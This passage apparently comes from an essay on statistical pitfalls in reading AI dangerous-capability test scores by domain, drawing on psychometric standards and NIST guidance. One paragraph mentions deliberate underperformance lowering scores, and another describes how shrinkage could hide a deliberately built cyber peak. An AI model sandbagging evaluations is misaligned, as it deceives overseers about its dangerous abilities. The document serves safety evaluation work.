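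Unreliable differences predict poorly. Suppose that real differences in test ability correlate at 0.5 with real differences in job success, and that the experts' judgments of those differences have a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.31 × 0.6) = 0.22 with the original test and 0.35 with the larger one. With 40 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.31 to be significant. The developer would have about a 27% chance of finding the relationship with the original test and about 60% with the larger one, so failing to find it with either test would be weak evidence against it.

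### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

These safeguards mostly prevent false alarms, and a safety team could fairly object that false alarms are the less serious mistake. A company that wrongly decides its model is dangerous at hacking loses time and money, but other people may get hurt if it wrongly decides the model is safe.

The objection is right about level claims. A company that wants to keep its expected losses low should take precautions whenever

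probability of danger > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should take precautions whenever the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The invented model scored 66% in cyber, where the danger threshold is 70%. With a standard error of 4.7 points, its true score has roughly a 20% chance of being 70% or more. The company should therefore take precautions, even though the best estimate is below the threshold. If the larger test also gave 66%, the chance would be under 1%, so a company that finds precautions expensive has a reason to pay for better tests.

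Correcting for multiple comparisons can do harm, because the more domains a company tests, the less likely it is to notice a danger in any one of them. Suppose a company raises an alarm only when a score is significantly above the threshold, and the model's true score in one domain is 9.4 points above it. The company would raise the alarm 64% of the time if it tested that domain alone, but 31% of the time if it tested eight domains and applied a Bonferroni correction.

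The correction should apply to low scores, which are the reassuring ones, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to understate ability. The model described earlier, with a true accuracy of two thirds in all eight domains, typically had a lowest score of about 60%. Its highest score was too high by about as much, but overestimating ability leads to extra caution. Refusals, poor tools and deliberate underperformance also lower scores, and the standard error doesn't include these effects. So a company needs more evidence to be reassured by a weak domain than to be concerned about a strong one.

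Biology is the invented model's weakest domain relative to other models, and its score of 61% is below the threshold. If the developer had planned to check only biology, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval would be 68.7%, and biology would pass. But if the developer checks eight domains and declares any that pass to be safe, the limit has to allow for eight chances to be wrong, so it rises to 72.7% and biology fails. On the larger test, the limits would be 64.7% for biology and 69.7% for cyber, so both would pass. But cyber would pass by only 0.3 points, and an attacker's setup would probably score several points higher than the average setup.

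Shrinkage can hide a real peak. The combined estimate for cyber is 61%, which is 13 points above the reference average of 48%. If the assumptions behind it are correct, the chance that the true score is 70% or higher falls from about 20% to about 0.1%. But those assumptions treat the model as a typical member of the reference group, in which large specific strengths are rare. If the model's cyber ability were 15 points above its own average, the combined estimate would on average show a peak of less than 5 points. Developers can produce such a model on purpose, as the developer in this example tried to do.

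Shrinkage also raises low scores, which is useful for safety. The biology estimate rises from 61% to about 64%, because a model this good at everything else probably scored below its true ability in biology. To judge the level of a dangerous ability, a cautious tester can calculate both the raw and the combined estimates and use the higher one.

False alarms are still a problem. If a company tests eight domains and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, about a third of the models that are exactly at the limit of what it considers safe will set off at least one. It makes sense to start with a less disruptive response, such as delaying the release while testers write new questions, and to save more disruptive ones for alarms that persist.

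The argument from costs doesn't justify looser standards for difference claims, because the company can restrict the model on its cyber score alone. Acting on a false difference can also lead to a miss. If the safety team moves its biology testers to cyber because of the 12-point gap, it will be less likely to find a danger in biology, where the model may be nearly as strong. The two kinds of claim therefore need different rules:

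| Safeguard | Level claim about danger | Difference claim |
|---|---|---|
| Common scale | Tie the threshold to real harm | Tie the domains to one another |
| Setup | Use the strongest one available | Use equally good ones in both domains |
| Number of comparisons | Correct before declaring domains safe, not before raising an alarm | Correct for every pair considered |
| Added value | Not required | Required, unless the score borrows from the total |
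| Shrinkage | Never use it to cancel an alarm | Report the shrunken difference and its interval |
| Fresh questions | Needed before withdrawing an alarm | Needed before presenting the difference as a finding |
| Outside result | The score predicts success at harmful tasks | The difference predicts a difference in success |

### Testing standards and AI guidance

Educational and psychological testing has had rules about profiles for decades. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, told publishers to show that separate scores from one test are distinct. Under Standard 1.14 of the 2014 edition, anyone who suggests interpreting "subscores, score differences, or profiles" should provide a rationale and evidence for doing so. The commentary adds that evidence for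 two separate scores doesn't necessarily justify interpreting the difference between them. A publisher that encourages people to read differences should also report how reliable those differences are.

Two other standards in the chapter would matter for AI reports. Under Standard 1.3, if people are likely to interpret a score in a way that nobody has checked, the publisher should say so and strongly caution them about it. Under Standard 1.24, when a test is used to help assign people to treatments, there should be evidence, where feasible, that people with different scores benefit from different treatments. Most profile-based teaching advice lacks this evidence.

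These professional standards didn't stop psychologists from reading subtest profiles, but they do make clear who has to provide the evidence.

Current AI guidance covers calculating scores more fully than interpreting them. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, states that interpreting results is "not in scope". It also leaves out red-team testing, in which people try to get around a model's safeguards, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

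*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that common ways of analyzing AI tests may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. For example, an analysis may confuse a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions with its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. In a study of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, NIST used statistical models to estimate accuracy on the wider range and to show how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. The same approach could separate real differences between domains from error. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for public comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026, and said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

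Even careful statistical advice can leave profiles out. Mandujano Reyes's method includes 14 subject categories, but treats them as groups of related questions whose effect on the error has to be estimated. It has no term for a model being especially good at one subject, because its purpose is to rank models overall. A version for profiles would need that term:

score = overall average + model effect + domain effect + model-by-domain effect + question effect + remaining error

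The model effect is how good the model is in general, and the domain effect is how easy the test is. Only the model-by-domain effect describes the model's own strengths and weaknesses, and estimating it properly takes many models and many questions in every domain. A developer could follow Standard 1.3 with much less work, by adding a sentence to its table of domain scores saying that it hasn't checked whether the differences between the scores mean anything.
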